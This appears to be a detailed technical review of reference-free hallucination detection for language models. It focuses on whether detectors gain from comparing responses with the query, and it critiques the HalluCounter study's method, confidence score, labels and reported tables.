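No detector of the form f(R) can distinguish the two rows in any pair. For "Ulm", semantic entropy is 0 in both rows. An alignment check would flag the second row, because the question is about time and the response is a place.

The gain from including the query depends on how often models give answers that suit a different question. Suppose all five samples are "Ulm" for 20 questions in a test set, of which 19 ask "where" and one asks "when". Without the query, the best policy is to pass all 20, which gives one error that including the query would remove. The improvement is 5 percentage points on these 20 cases, and far less over a large test set unless such answers are common.

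The misplaced "Ulm" would be a "faithfulness hallucination" as *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) uses the term, because it departs from the user's instructions. It is less clearly a hallucination under the narrower definition, because a place name makes no claim without a question.

In the harder Canberra example, the query changes the verdict, so an ideal detector would do better with it. An alignment check would not, because Canberra is an Australian city and fits both questions. To catch the error, a detector would need to use the fact that Sydney and Melbourne are far larger. The formal argument covers everything a detector could do with the query, including answering it correctly, and checking alignment is only a small part of that. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a wrong answer that every sample repeats a self-consistent error. They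 found that semantic entropy distinguished such errors from correct answers about as well as guessing. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) reports that adding token probabilities doesn't solve the problem either.

With the prime numbers, a detector that looks for disagreement makes the opposite mistake and raises a false alarm. Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* that consistency checks are unsuitable when a question has several valid answers. A detector could use the query to judge how much variety to expect, but checking whether each number fits the question would not provide that information.

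### Non-answers and refusals

The HalluCounter study includes real examples of responses that don't answer the query. Urlana and colleagues drew ten responses to each of many clues from *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show. One clue reads 'Could go in an "nct" category. Period', and the expected answer is "succinct", which ends in those letters. Six of the ten responses were "Okay", "Alright" or "Certainly", and the other four were differently worded complaints about missing context or relevance. If a detector treated the six as one meaning and the four as another, the discrete semantic entropy would be 0.67 nats, lower than the 0.90 nats for the ten answers about the bridge, even though those answers named years.

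Another clue is the line "I didn't kill my wife!" from *The Fugitive*. All ten responses began "I am unable to provide", and most then mentioned criminal activity or misleading information. A detector that grouped these refusals together would find no uncertainty.

A detector that examines what the responses say, as well as whether they agree, can identify that "Okay" states no fact without using the query. These examples are therefore weaker evidence for checking the query than they appear. An agreement score discards most of the content of R, so adding an alignment check may partly make up for that loss. A list of stock refusal phrases might provide some of the same benefit. "Ulm" is a better test of whether the query is necessary, because nothing about the word itself suggests that it is a poor answer.

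HalluCounter classified both sets of responses as hallucinated. This agrees with the study's labelling rule, which instructed a language model to mark a response as hallucinated if the correct answer was completely absent. Yet the error analysis lists both cases as detector failures, under the heading "answer denial". Such cases were uncommon in the human-labelled test set, making up 2.4% of the hand-checked *Jeopardy!* examples and 3.8% of those from a collection of science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. There were none in the examples checked from Llama 3 70B.

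In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that a refusal or an admission of uncertainty should not count as a hallucination. Unlike a confident error, "I don't know" gives the reader a reason to check. Of 24 first authors of hallucination papers who answered a survey, 23 said that the two should be kept apart, but only four said that their own work had done so. When Kim and colleagues re-evaluated existing detectors on two models, the detectors flagged expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors.

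Suresh and colleagues put refusals and false answers in the same class because their aim is to find a correct response whenever one exists. To see how much this mattered, they searched for phrases such as "don't know" and "cannot". On two sets of trivia questions, these phrases appeared in at most 1.4% of the models' main responses. That figure slightly overestimates refusals, since one match was an answer about the song "Can't Hold Me Down". The labelling choice therefore had little effect on these questions, but it would matter more for a model that often declines to answer.

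Kim and colleagues have the stronger argument if the aim is to find false content presented as fact, since a plain refusal contains none. Their distinction also matters when evaluating alignment checks. An alignment check is likely to flag "I don't know" because it doesn't supply what the question asked for. If the labels count refusals as hallucinations, these flags count as correct detections even though the model only admitted it didn't know. A company may still want to know when its chatbot fails to answer, but it can record that as a separate problem.

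### Answering a slightly different question

A response can also address most of a query and miss one condition. Hao, Yu and You (2025), in *Beyond Facts*, call this intent hallucination. They break a query q into a set of requirements C(q), such as a place, a date or the number of items wanted. The response should depend on exactly those requirements, but the model may respond as if it had received a different set, Ĉ(q), with one missing or changed.

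This is one way wrong answers could agree. If the model drops the same requirement every time, all the samples answer the same altered question, and they may be as consistent as answers to the original. In an example from Hao and colleagues, a user asks for three Spanish explorers who sailed around the world, and GPT-4o includes Ferdinand Magellan, who was born in Portugal. They present this as a factually accurate answer that ignores part of the query. The example isn't very clean, because Magellan died in the Philippines in 1521, before his expedition completed the voyage. Hao and colleagues also found that models tended to name famous people who didn't meet the conditions, and this preference would probably make the same wrong name recur across samples.

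In another example, the user asks for a summary of an article but doesn't attach one, and the model summarises an article it made up. Comparing samples is more likely to catch this, since the invented article would probably change from one sample to the next.

Hao and colleagues built FAITHQA, a benchmark of 20,068 queries, and tested seven models from 2024 on samples of 150 questions. On factual questions with several conditions, the share of responses that met every requirement ranged from 20% for Mistral 7B to 57% for Llama 3 70B. The models did much worse when the researchers removed one of three articles needed for a summary. They should have pointed out the gap or asked for the missing text, but between 4% and 11% of responses got full marks. Newer models may well do better. Perfect responses were rarer for the harder factual questions, those with more than four requirements, in 16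 of 21 comparisons across models and topics. Performance therefore declined less consistently as requirements were added than Hao and colleagues say.

Their detector, Constraint Score, checks alignment one requirement at a time. GPT-4o lists the requirements, sorts them into mandatory, important and optional, and decides whether the response satisfies each one. The score is

10 × (total weight of satisfied requirements) / (total weight of all requirements)

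In the query about explorers, the subject, action and country are mandatory requirements, and the number of names is an important one. If we give each mandatory requirement a made-up weight of 3 and the important one a weight of 2, the total is 11. A list of three explorers who meet every condition except the country earns 8 of the 11 points, or 7.3 out of 10.

On 1,000 responses that people had also scored, Constraint Score had a mean squared error of 0.50, compared with 4.72 for a language model's single rating of how well each response addressed the query. The comparison favours Constraint Score because the human scorers used the same requirement-by-requirement method. Still, it suggests that one overall judgement of alignment can differ a lot from a careful check of each requirement.

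### Questions with false premises

Sometimes the question itself is faulty. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this a semantic illusion, and Kim and colleagues use the term for errors that a model corrects under some other wording or setting.

If a model answered "two" in all five samples, the responses would agree with each other and supply the number the question asked for, so they would pass both a consistency check and an alignment check. "It was Noah, not Moses" would be a better response, but a crude alignment check could rate it lower because it gives no number and contradicts an assumption in the question. The question about who first travelled to Mars also contains a false assumption, as does a request to summarise an article that isn't there.

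*Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of false-premise questions for models that handle both images and text, covering 13 subtypes of false premise. Models at the time struggled to recognise these premises, although extra training helped. Detecting these errors requires the query, but the detector has to check whether the query's premises are true, not whether the response matches the query.

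### How much of the query is already in the responses?

Long answers often restate the question. A model asked where Einstein was born may reply "Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, in southern Germany", from which a reader could infer the question. If R almost determines q, then p(q, R) is almost the same as p(R), and including the query adds almost no information. This objection is weaker for short answers, including those in the HalluCounter study, which limited responses to 32 tokens.

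Even in a long answer, though, the restated question is the one the model answered, which may not be the one the user asked. In the notation of Hao and colleagues, the responses reveal Ĉ(q), not C(q). The sentence about Ulm would still be complete and true if the user had asked when Einstein was born, but it wouldn't show that the user wanted a date. The responses are a good substitute for the query only when the model has interpreted it correctly, and an alignment check would be most useful when it hasn't. Capable models probably rarely misinterpret simple factual questions, so the overall gain from the check could still be small.

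Checking whether sampled responses agree may also catch much off-topic content without the query, because a model that strays from the subject is unlikely to stray in the same direction every time. The SelfCheckGPT biographies offer some support for this. Manakul and colleagues labelled sentences unrelated to the topic as major inaccuracies, and their best method detected major inaccuracies well above chance without using the query.

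But the same label covered sentences that were "entirely hallucinated". An invented career for a real person would vary between samples because the model is guessing, so the result is weak evidence about statements that are true but irrelevant. The argument also does not apply to stock phrases. The ten refusals in response to the clue from *The Fugitive* were irrelevant, but their wording was nearly the same.

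Even where the query matters, a particular way of using it may not help. The ideal detector in the formal argument knows the exact probabilities, while a real one has to estimate them from limited data, and an extra input can mislead it. HalluCounter does compare each response with the query, yet it passed five identical answers of "Goldfinger" to a clue about a record that is "an oldie but this", where the answer was "goodie". (Urlana and colleagues file this case under "complete inconsistency", although the five answers were the same.)

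Yao, Feng and Xia (2026), in *When Answers Stray from Questions*, provide a more systematic example with a white-box detector. They take the lists of numbers that represent the question and the answer inside the model, and subtract from the answer the part that points in the same direction as the question. One version of their classifier uses only what remains. Another also gets numbers representing the question itself. They compared both with SAPLMA, an earlier classifier that uses only the answer's representation. Here are the AUCs on biomedical questions, averaged over four models:

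| Input to the classifier | Trained on biomedical questions | Trained on general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only (SAPLMA) | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Answer with the question's direction removed | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| The same, plus the question itself | 0.84 | 0.71 |

Including the question itself gave the best results when the training and test questions came from the same field. When they came from different fields, the classifier did worse on all four models with the question included than with the question used only for the subtraction. This may be because the question's features help the classifier learn which topics a model tends to get wrong, and those patterns don't carry over to a new field.

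## How does HalluCounter add the query to the comparison?

HalluCounter, published by Urlana and colleagues in December 2025, runs an NLI model on every query-response pair as well as on pairs of responses. A classifier then turns the results into a verdict. SelfCheckGPT computes its scores with fixed formulas, whereas HalluCounter's classifier learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each comparison, so it could in principle learn to ignore the query-response comparisons if they turned out to be useless.

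### Six numbers for each response

HalluCounter first sends the query to a language model k times. Urlana and colleagues set k to ten and the temperature to 1. They limited each token to the 50 most likely options, and then to the smallest group of those whose probabilities add up to 95%, which excludes the least likely continuations.

DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model fine-tuned for NLI, then reads two texts together and returns a raw score for each of the three labels. For response i, the comparison with the query gives Eq(i) for entailment, Nq(i) for neutral and Cq(i) for contradiction. The comparison with another response j gives e(i, j), n(i, j) and c(i, j), and HalluCounter averages each of these over the other k − 1 responses. For entailment, the average is

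Eavg(i) = Σ e(i, j) / (k − 1)

where the sum runs over every j except i. Navg(i) and Cavg(i) are the corresponding averages for neutral and contradiction. Each response therefore has six numbers, three describing how it relates to the query and three describing how it relates to the other responses.

Adding the query takes little extra computation. Ten responses form 45 pairs, or 90 if the NLI model reads each pair in both orders, and pairing the query with each response adds only 10 more.

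Unlike SelfCheckGPT's NLI variant, HalluCounter can keep the neutral score, so its classifier may be able to distinguish a response that contradicts the others from one that is unrelated to them. Urlana and colleagues also trained classifiers on subsets of the scores, such as only the three query scores, only the three agreement scores, or only the four scores for entailment and contradiction.

### From numbers to votes

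The classifier gives each response a vote of 1 for hallucination or 0 for none. One version combines several models built from decision trees, which sort responses by a series of threshold tests, such as whether Cavg is above 2.

The other version uses BERT, a small language model from 2018 that researchers often adapt for classification. BERT takes text as input, so HalluCounter writes the six numbers into a template that names each one, for example as the "query-response entailment score". Text is an awkward format for measurements because BERT breaks a number like 3.27 into fragments and has to learn from examples that it is larger than 2.98. BERT classifiers that received only numbers did well on several test sets, but their AUC on the human-labelled responses was 0.50, no better than guessing.

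BERT can also take the text of the query and response as input, alongside the six numbers. Urlana and colleagues recommend starting with this combination on new datasets, but the tree-based version had the best F1 on the human-labelled responses, using only the entailment and contradiction scores.

### The verdict and the chosen response

HalluCounter's final verdict is about the query: is this model prone to hallucinate when asked this question? If p₁, …, p_k are the votes on the k responses, the verdict is

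ŷ = 1 (hallucinated) if p₁ + p₂ + … + p_k ≥ k/2, and 0 otherwise.

A tie therefore counts as a hallucination. The confidence score is the share of votes that match the verdict:

confidence = (p₁ + … + p_k) / k if ŷ = 1
confidence = 1 − (p₁ + … + p_k) / k if ŷ = 0

HalluCounter also picks one response to show the user. If the verdict is "hallucinated", it picks the response with the lowest value of

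0.3 × Cq(i) + 0.7 × Cavg(i)

and otherwise the one with the highest value of

0.3 × Eq(i) + 0.7 × Eavg(i).

Urlana and colleagues chose the weights of 0.3 for the query and 0.7 for agreement after trying several combinations.

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened and gets five responses, three of which the classifier flags. The scores here are made up. They assume that the raw contradiction score is 4 between two different years and −4 between two identical ones:

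| Response | Vote | Cq | Cavg | 0.3 × Cq + 0.7 × Cavg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1934 | 1 | −1.0 | 4.0 | 2.50 |
| 1936 | 1 | −0.8 | 4.0 | 2.56 |
| 1952 | 1 | −0.6 | 4.0 | 2.62 |
| 1932 | 0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 1.10 |
| 1932 | 0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 1.10 |

The votes add up to 3, which is more than 2.5, so the verdict is "hallucinated". The confidence is 3/5, or 0.6.

The paper's formula and the accompanying text select different responses. The formula takes the minimum over all five responses, which gives 1932. The text restricts the choice to responses whose vote matches the verdict, which gives 1934. If the bridge did open in 1932, following the text would show the user a wrong year that the classifier had flagged, even though the classifier had passed a response with the correct year.

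The rule can also favour responses that don't answer the question. If "It is a steel bridge" replaced "1936" and had a contradiction score of −2 against each of the years and 1 against the query, its combined score would be 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−2) = −1.1. This would be the lowest of the five, because a remark about steel contradicts no date. Even if its contradiction score against the query were 4, its combined score would still be the lowest, at −0.2, compared with 0.05 for 1932. In this example, a weight of 0.3 is too small for the query to rule out an irrelevant response. Something similar may have happened with the clue about an "nct" category, for which HalluCounter chose "The answer is: Not applicable to the context."

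Urlana and colleagues asked people to judge the chosen responses for 500 queries from each source. The judges agreed with the choice 82.4% of the time for *Jeopardy!* clues and 84% for the other questions in the human-labelled set. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 75.8% and 86%. But the judges took HalluCounter's verdict into account, so they could apparently agree with the choice of a wrong response if HalluCounter had labelled it a hallucination.

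### A share of votes, not a chance of being right

A confidence of 0.6 in the bridge example means that three of five votes agreed, not that the verdict has a 60% chance of being correct. A classifier that flagged every response to every question would always have a confidence of 1.0, however often it was wrong.

At the other extreme, a classifier that voted by tossing a coin would still get a fairly high confidence score, because the score is the share of votes on whichever side has more. Its average confidence would be 75% with three responses, 69% with five and 62% with ten. The formula itself could therefore explain some of the decline that Urlana and colleagues found on the human-labelled *Jeopardy!* clues, where confidence fell from 87% with three responses to 82% with ten.

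The score also depends heavily on response consistency. If all the responses to a query are identical, their six numbers and their votes are identical too, so the confidence must be 100% whether the verdict is right or wrong. Five answers of "Canberra" to the question about Australia's largest city would get 100% confidence even if the classifier labeled them all as not hallucinated.

Confidence can be much higher than accuracy. For Llama 3 70B on *Jeopardy!* clues, average confidence was 100% for every number of responses tested, but the best classifier had an F1 of only 0.72. The paper's abstract reports "over 90% average confidence in hallucination detection", which a reader could easily mistake for accuracy. On the human-labelled questions, confidence was between 82% and 88%, depending on the source and the number of responses. Urlana and colleagues tried one closed model, GPT-4o mini,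 and report confidence scores of 90% and 83% for it but no accuracy.

To get a true probability, one would have to check the verdicts at each confidence level against the correct answers and count how many were right.

### Questions, models and labels

Urlana and colleagues built a dataset called HalluCounterEval to train and test the classifiers. It includes 24,665 training clues and 2,741 test clues from *Jeopardy!*, on subjects from rivers to television. The other 50,695 training questions and 5,633 test questions come from four collections on Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets, and cover science, mathematics and general knowledge. The researchers removed questions that had fewer than five words, contained web addresses or asked the reader to fill in a blank.

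Six open models supplied the responses: TinyLlama 1.1B, Phi-3.5-mini, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B, and Llama 3 (8B and 70B). All are small or old by the standards of late 2026. Their instructions were to give only the answer, and a 32-token limit left little room to work through a maths problem.

Training the classifier requires a label for every response. The researchers had three people label 500 responses, then compared these labels with automatic ones. Searching each response for the exact correct answer matched the human labels only 69.4% of the time, while three language models matched them between 89.4% and 89.8% of the time. The researchers chose one of these models, Qwen2.5-32B, because it was open and needed less compute. They gave it the question, the correct answer and the response, and told it to label the response as accurate if the correct answer appeared even partially, so a response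 that also contained a false detail could pass.

Roughly one automatic label in ten differs from a human judgement, given the 89.4% agreement. Fourteen of the 16 test sets also use automatic labels, so a classifier could score well on them partly by learning the labelling model's mistakes. The other two cover 956 *Jeopardy!* clues and 1,000 Kaggle questions, with ten responses to each. Three human annotators labelled these 19,560 responses, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.83.

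HalluCounter needs no reference answers once trained, but training it requires thousands of questions with known answers and responses labelled against those answers. A classifier trained on one subject may still work on another, since one trained on *Jeopardy!* had an AUC of 0.80 on the Kaggle questions.

A classifier that reads the query could learn to flag anything that looks like a maths problem, without checking whether the response addresses it. Word problems from the MathQA collection make up 65% of the Kaggle test questions. On the human-labelled MathQA responses, some BERT classifiers were right 97% of the time despite an AUC of 0.50, which implies that almost all the responses were wrong and the classifiers were flagging everything.

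The wording of the answers can reveal the label too. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) tests detectors that judge whether a passage supports an answer. On a filtered version of the HaluBench benchmark, a simple word-count classifier had an AUC of 0.84 when it saw only the answer. This doesn't show that HalluCounterEval has the same flaw, but it makes an improvement from giving BERT the text weak evidence that checking alignment helps. The query scores are a cleaner test because they don't directly show the classifier the question.

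### Can a question entail its answer?

It is unclear what the query scores measure. A question such as "Where was Einstein born?" makes no claim, so strictly speaking it cannot entail or contradict anything. But an NLI model returns three scores for any pair of texts, including one that contains a question.

Perhaps the model treats the question as a statement of what the question assumes, here that Einstein was born somewhere. Both "Einstein was born in Ulm" and the false answer "Einstein was born in Munich" entail that statement. The score would then reflect whether the response is on the right subject, which is part of alignment, but not whether it is true.

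Even this reading would miss some poorly aligned responses. "When was Einstein born?" assumes that he was born at some time, and "Einstein was born in Ulm" entails that too. The response would get a high entailment score although it gives a place instead of a date. The score also depends on the order of the texts. Urlana and colleagues describe joining the query to the response, which suggests that the query comes first, as the premise. In that order, responses naming the right city and the wrong city should both be scored as neutral, because the fact that Einstein was born somewhere doesn't determine which city it was.

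Contradiction can be misleading too. A model asked "Is Canberra the largest city in Australia?" might correctly reply "No, Sydney is larger". If the NLI model treats the question as a statement, this reply contradicts it.

*Jeopardy!* clues differ in that many are descriptions or statements with a gap, such as "an oldie but this". These come closer to making a claim, but the response is usually just a word or two and makes no claim.

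The short responses also weaken the comparisons among responses. When asked about a machine that sends letters over a telephone line, one model answered "Modem" eight times and named a fax machine twice. These answers conflict only when read with the question, because on their own they are just the names of two devices. For this reason, Kuhn and colleagues attach the question to both answers being compared when they compute semantic entropy. HalluCounter compares the question with each response but leaves it out when comparing the responses with one another, where its role would be clearer.

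The query scores can still be useful, because a trained classifier can use any pattern in them, whatever the labels are supposed to mean. For example, if refusals tend to get different scores from names and dates, the classifier can learn to recognise refusals. With only the three query scores, the tree-based classifier had an AUC between 0.58 and 0.67 on the *Jeopardy!* test sets when Qwen supplied the training labels, and between 0.49 and 0.60 on the Kaggle ones. The scores therefore contain some information about the trivia answers and very little about the Kaggle answers.

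Some of that information may have nothing to do with the query. Urlana and colleagues warn that their NLI model tends to give high entailment scores to longer texts. They also found that it often gives high scores to kinds of text pairs it hasn't seen before, and a question followed by a bare answer may well be one. The 32-token limit kept differences in length small in their experiments. In ordinary use, one response might be a sentence and another several paragraphs, so the formula that picks the response with the highest entailment could favour the longest.

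### Rewriting the question and answer as a statement

Urlana and colleagues took the idea of query-response scores from *Using contradictions improves question answering systems* (Fortier-Dubois and Rosati, 2022), which describes a different comparison. In that paper, the premise is a passage that contains the information needed to answer the question, and the hypothesis is a statement that combines the question with a proposed answer. For example, "What is the most abundant metal in the Earth crust?" and "Copper" become "The most abundant metal in the Earth crust is copper", and the NLI model judges whether the passage supports it. Both texts make claims, so entailment has its usual meaning. But the method needs a passage, which a reference-free detector doesn't have.

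Fortier-Dubois and Rosati call the rewriting step "critical" because the answer has to match the format that NLI requires, but HalluCounter omits it. In their tests across nine multiple-choice datasets, adding the entailment and contradiction scores to the answering model's own confidence raised average accuracy only from 84.08% to 84.57%. The neutral score had almost no effect. Their results support using contradiction when an answer can be checked against a source, but give little reason to expect that comparing an answer with a bare question will work.

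Rewriting a question and its answer as a statement is hard to automate. Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018) developed a method in *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*. To combine "Where does Jim go to buy groceries?" with "Trader Joe's", software has to work out that "where" belongs with "go" and not with "buy", then supply the missing preposition. Their neural network matched a human writer's sentence exactly in 44% to 57% of examples, depending on the dataset. Many of the other sentences were probably acceptable, since there is often more than one good way to write them. Fortier-Dubois and Rosati had more trouble with long or complicated questions, where their software often left the answer out. When less than half of the answer appeared, they added the answer to the end of the statement.

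Even a perfect rewrite wouldn't make the NLI labels a test of correctness. Demszky and colleagues point out that a wrong answer doesn't always contradict the passage, and that an answer to an unanswerable question isn't always neutral. For example, a passage that reports only that a score was negative contradicts the answer "10", even though it doesn't give the exact score.

For a detector without a passage, rewriting responses as statements that include the query would mainly help with comparing them to each other. "The bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1934" clearly conflict, while "1932" and "1934" may not. But rewriting doesn't produce an alignment score, because once every statement includes the query, it can only be compared with the other responses.

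Rewriting could even hide poor alignment between the query and the answer. Given "When was Einstein born?" and "Ulm", a good rewriting program might well produce "Einstein was born in Ulm", which removes the only sign that the answer didn't fit the question.

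## How much accuracy does ignoring the query cost?

Leaving out the query scores lowered the AUC of HalluCounter's tree-based classifier by about 1 point (0.01) on the human-labelled *Jeopardy!* clues and 4 points on the human-labelled Kaggle questions. The query scores account for less than half of HalluCounter's much larger lead over other detectors, which Urlana and colleagues emphasise and which averages 10 to 21 points of F1.

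### The lead over other detectors

The study compares HalluCounter with eight other detectors on the human-labelled questions. Here are the results for HalluCounter and four of them:

| Detector | F1, *Jeopardy!* | AUC, *Jeopardy!* | F1, Kaggle | AUC, Kaggle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluCounter | 0.743 | 0.82 | 0.782 | 0.76 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt variant | 0.651 | 0.811 | 0.674 | 0.755 |
| InterrogateLLM | 0.427 | 0.813 | 0.671 | 0.899 |
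| SAPLMA | 0.668 | 0.725 | 0.716 | 0.773 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.441 | 0.70 | 0.707 | 0.567 |

InterrogateLLM has a model reconstruct the question from the answer. SAPLMA is a white-box classifier, and length-normalised entropy is a grey-box score.

HalluCounter has the best F1 on both datasets. Its lead over SelfCheckGPT is smaller on AUC, at about 1 point on *Jeopardy!* and half a point on Kaggle. InterrogateLLM's AUC nearly matches HalluCounter's on *Jeopardy!* and is 14 points higher on Kaggle, where SAPLMA's is also slightly higher.

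F1 and AUC give such different results partly because F1 depends on the threshold for flagging an answer. On *Jeopardy!*, InterrogateLLM ranks responses nearly as well as HalluCounter but has an F1 of only 0.427. Urlana and colleagues set it to flag any answer whose reconstructed questions had an average similarity to the original of 0.91 or less, whereas HalluCounter's classifier learned which answers to flag from labelled responses to the same kind of question. Using those labels to set InterrogateLLM's threshold would have made the comparison fairer.

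SelfCheckGPT's F1 also changed between versions of the paper. Urlana and colleagues' preprint reports 0.55 on *Jeopardy!* and 0.37 on Kaggle, while the published version reports 0.651 and 0.674. Both versions describe the same set-up, with Qwen2.5-32B judging whether the samples support the answer, and HalluCounter's own scores are the same in both. SelfCheckGPT is therefore a poor baseline for judging a 10-point lead, since its Kaggle score changed by 30 points. The preprint also includes a third dataset, FreebaseQA, on which SelfCheckGPT scored 0.91 and HalluCounter 0.96.

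Training gives HalluCounter another advantage. It learned from tens of thousands of questions like those in the test, with a label for every response, while SelfCheckGPT and InterrogateLLM used no labels. SAPLMA also learned from examples, and its F1 is the closest to HalluCounter's on both datasets.

HalluCounter's Kaggle results may come from two different classifiers. The reported F1 of 0.78 matches the tree-based version, which uses only entailment and contradiction scores and had an AUC of 0.69. The reported AUC of 0.76 matches the BERT version, which also reads the text of the question and answer and had an F1 of 0.68. If so, neither classifier clearly beats SelfCheckGPT on both measures. The tree-based one trails it by more than 6 points of AUC, and the BERT one leads it by less than 1 point of F1.

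InterrogateLLM's 0.899 on Kaggle also needs caution. HalluCounter's Kaggle figures elsewhere in the paper are averages of four AUCs, one for each source of questions, so a detector gains nothing by separating maths questions from the rest. The paper doesn't specify whether InterrogateLLM's figure is also an average. If it comes from all 1,000 questions pooled together, a detector would get a higher AUC simply by rating maths answers as more likely to be hallucinated, because the models got almost all of them wrong. InterrogateLLM would probably rate them this way whether or not they were correct, since nobody can reconstruct a long word problem from an answer like "42".

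### The same classifier with and without the query

A fairer test keeps the classifier, training questions and labels the same and changes only the classifier's input scores. Urlana and colleagues ran this test. With only the three agreement scores, the tree-based classifier had an F1 of 0.73 on the human-labelled *Jeopardy!* clues and 0.76 on the Kaggle questions. Adding the three query scores raised these figures to 0.74 and 0.77.

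The version without the query was therefore already 8 or 9 F1 points ahead of SelfCheckGPT, and adding the query widened the lead by 1 point. About nine-tenths of the lead must come from something other than the query, such as the training, the threshold or the way HalluCounter compares responses.

Here are the AUCs for the same classifier, trained on Qwen's labels. The bottom row uses human labels for testing, and the others use Qwen's:

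| Source of the responses | *Jeopardy!*, agreement only | *Jeopardy!*, with query | Change in points | Kaggle, agreement only | Kaggle, with query | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.68 | 0.75 | +7 | 0.61 | 0.68 | +7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.77 | 0.79 | +2 | 0.63 | 0.64 | +1 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.73 | 0.76 | +3 | 0.49 | 0.55 | +6 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.69 | 0.70 | +1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
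| Llama 3 8B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.70 | +1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.54 | 0.60 | +6 | 0.77 | 0.76 | −1 |
| Mixture of the six models | 0.81 | 0.83 | +2 | 0.72 | 0.73 | +1 |
| Human-labelled set | 0.83 | 0.84 | +1 | 0.66 | 0.70 | +4 |

Across the six individual models and two datasets, the query scores raise the AUC by just under 3 points on average, with a median gain of 1.5. They rarely do harm, but in six of the twelve comparisons they change the AUC by no more than 1 point in either direction.

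Query scores seem to help most where agreement alone detects hallucinations poorly. All four gains of 6 or 7 points occur where agreement alone had an AUC of 0.68 or less. However, query scores did little for Phi and Gemma on Kaggle, where agreement was also weak. The smallest model, TinyLlama, gains 7 points on each dataset, but the largest, Llama 3 70B, also gains 6 on *Jeopardy!*, so large gains are not limited to weak models.

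Llama 3 70B on *Jeopardy!* is the clearest case for using the query. Agreement alone had an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing, while the query scores alone reached 0.61. Perhaps this model repeated its wrong answers so consistently that agreement barely distinguished them from correct ones. HalluCounter's confidence of 100% on these clues fits that explanation, since identical responses always get identical votes. Using the query helped, but an AUC of 0.61 is still poor.

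On the human-labelled sets, the query scores alone had an AUC of 0.63 for *Jeopardy!* and 0.51 for Kaggle. It may seem odd that scores no better than guessing on Kaggle could add 4 points to the agreement scores. Two weak signals can be more useful in combination, for instance if the query scores help the classifier recognise when to distrust agreement. The breakdown by source offers a less flattering explanation:

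| Human-labelled Kaggle questions | Agreement only | With query | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.77 | 0.78 | +1 |
| Science (SciQ) | 0.74 | 0.71 | −3 |
| Maths (MathQA) | 0.58 | 0.67 | +9 |
| Maths (MathQSA) | 0.56 | 0.62 | +6 |

The whole gain comes from the maths problems. About 97% of the MathQA responses were wrong, so the classifier's ranking of a few correct ones could shift the AUC a lot. Adding the query made the ranking worse for science questions, which are more like the factual queries that consistency-based detectors usually handle. Before rounding, the average gain over the four sources is closer to 3 points than to 4.

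The gain on *Jeopardy!* is small enough to be due to chance. Urlana and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and ten responses to one clue are far from independent, so the effective sample size is closer to the 956 clues than to the 9,560 responses. If each clue counted as one observation, the standard error of an AUC of 0.83 would be about 1.3 points. The difference between two classifiers tested on the same clues has a smaller error than that, but a gain of 1 point is still hard to distinguish from zero.

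Changing the training labels gives similar results. When the classifier learned from exact-match labels, which depend on whether the correct answer appears in the response, adding the query raised AUC from 0.80 to 0.82 on the human-labelled *Jeopardy!* clues and from 0.65 to 0.68 on the Kaggle questions. This makes it less likely that the gain comes only from how Qwen labelled the data. The exact-match results for individual models are less reliable, because Gemma 7B's scores for each *Jeopardy!* subject are identical to Llama 3 8B's in every digit, which is probably a copying error.

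### What else moves the score by a few points?

Urlana and colleagues also tried adding two crude measurements, the response's token count and punctuation count, to the six NLI scores. With the classifier otherwise unchanged, AUC on the human-labelled questions rose from 0.84 to 0.85 for *Jeopardy!* and from 0.70 to 0.74 for Kaggle. Adding the query scores had produced the same gains of 1 and 4 points.

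Token and punctuation counts don't measure whether a response addresses the query, so a gain of this size is weak evidence that the query scores measure alignment. The NLI model favours longer texts, so the query scores may partly measure length. A classifier that used agreement scores and token counts without query scores would help settle this, but the paper doesn't include one.

The choice of NLI labels affects accuracy far more than including the query does. A classifier that used only the contradiction scores, from both the query and the other responses, had an AUC of 0.71 on the human-labelled *Jeopardy!* clues and 0.59 on the Kaggle questions, 13 and 11 points below the classifier that used all six scores. Adding the two entailment scores recovered almost all of the loss, raising the AUC to 0.84 and 0.69. Someone improving a consistency-based detector would therefore do better to check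 that it measures entailment as well as contradiction before considering whether to include the query.

Going from three responses to ten changed the AUC by only 2 points at most for any model on either dataset. Running a detector with three responses costs less than a third as much as running it with ten, so this may be the more useful finding for a company paying for each response. The test always included the query scores, so it does not show whether the query would matter more with very few responses.

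These figures measure the value of only three scores, which may not capture everything a detector could learn from the query. NLI is not well suited to comparing a question directly with its answer, so a better alignment check might improve accuracy further. An alignment check also had little to catch on these questions, since non-answers caused few of the errors that Urlana and colleagues found by hand. Ignoring the query could reduce accuracy more for long instructions with several conditions.

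### A pair of columns that may be swapped

In the paper's summary tables, the query seems much more useful when the classifier is BERT. For the mixture of six models on Kaggle, BERT has an AUC of 0.74 with the query scores alone and 0.54 with the agreement scores alone. The tree-based classifier has almost the reverse, 0.53 and 0.72. Urlana and colleagues don't comment on the contradiction.

Someone probably swapped the two columns. The appendix breaks the BERT results down by source, and averaging those figures gives 0.54 for the query scores and 0.74 for agreement, the reverse of the summary. The same reversal occurs on all seven automatically labelled test sets for both *Jeopardy!* and Kaggle. The paper doesn't acknowledge an error, so this is an inference. The mistake could in principle be in the appendix, though the appendix agrees with the tree-based results.

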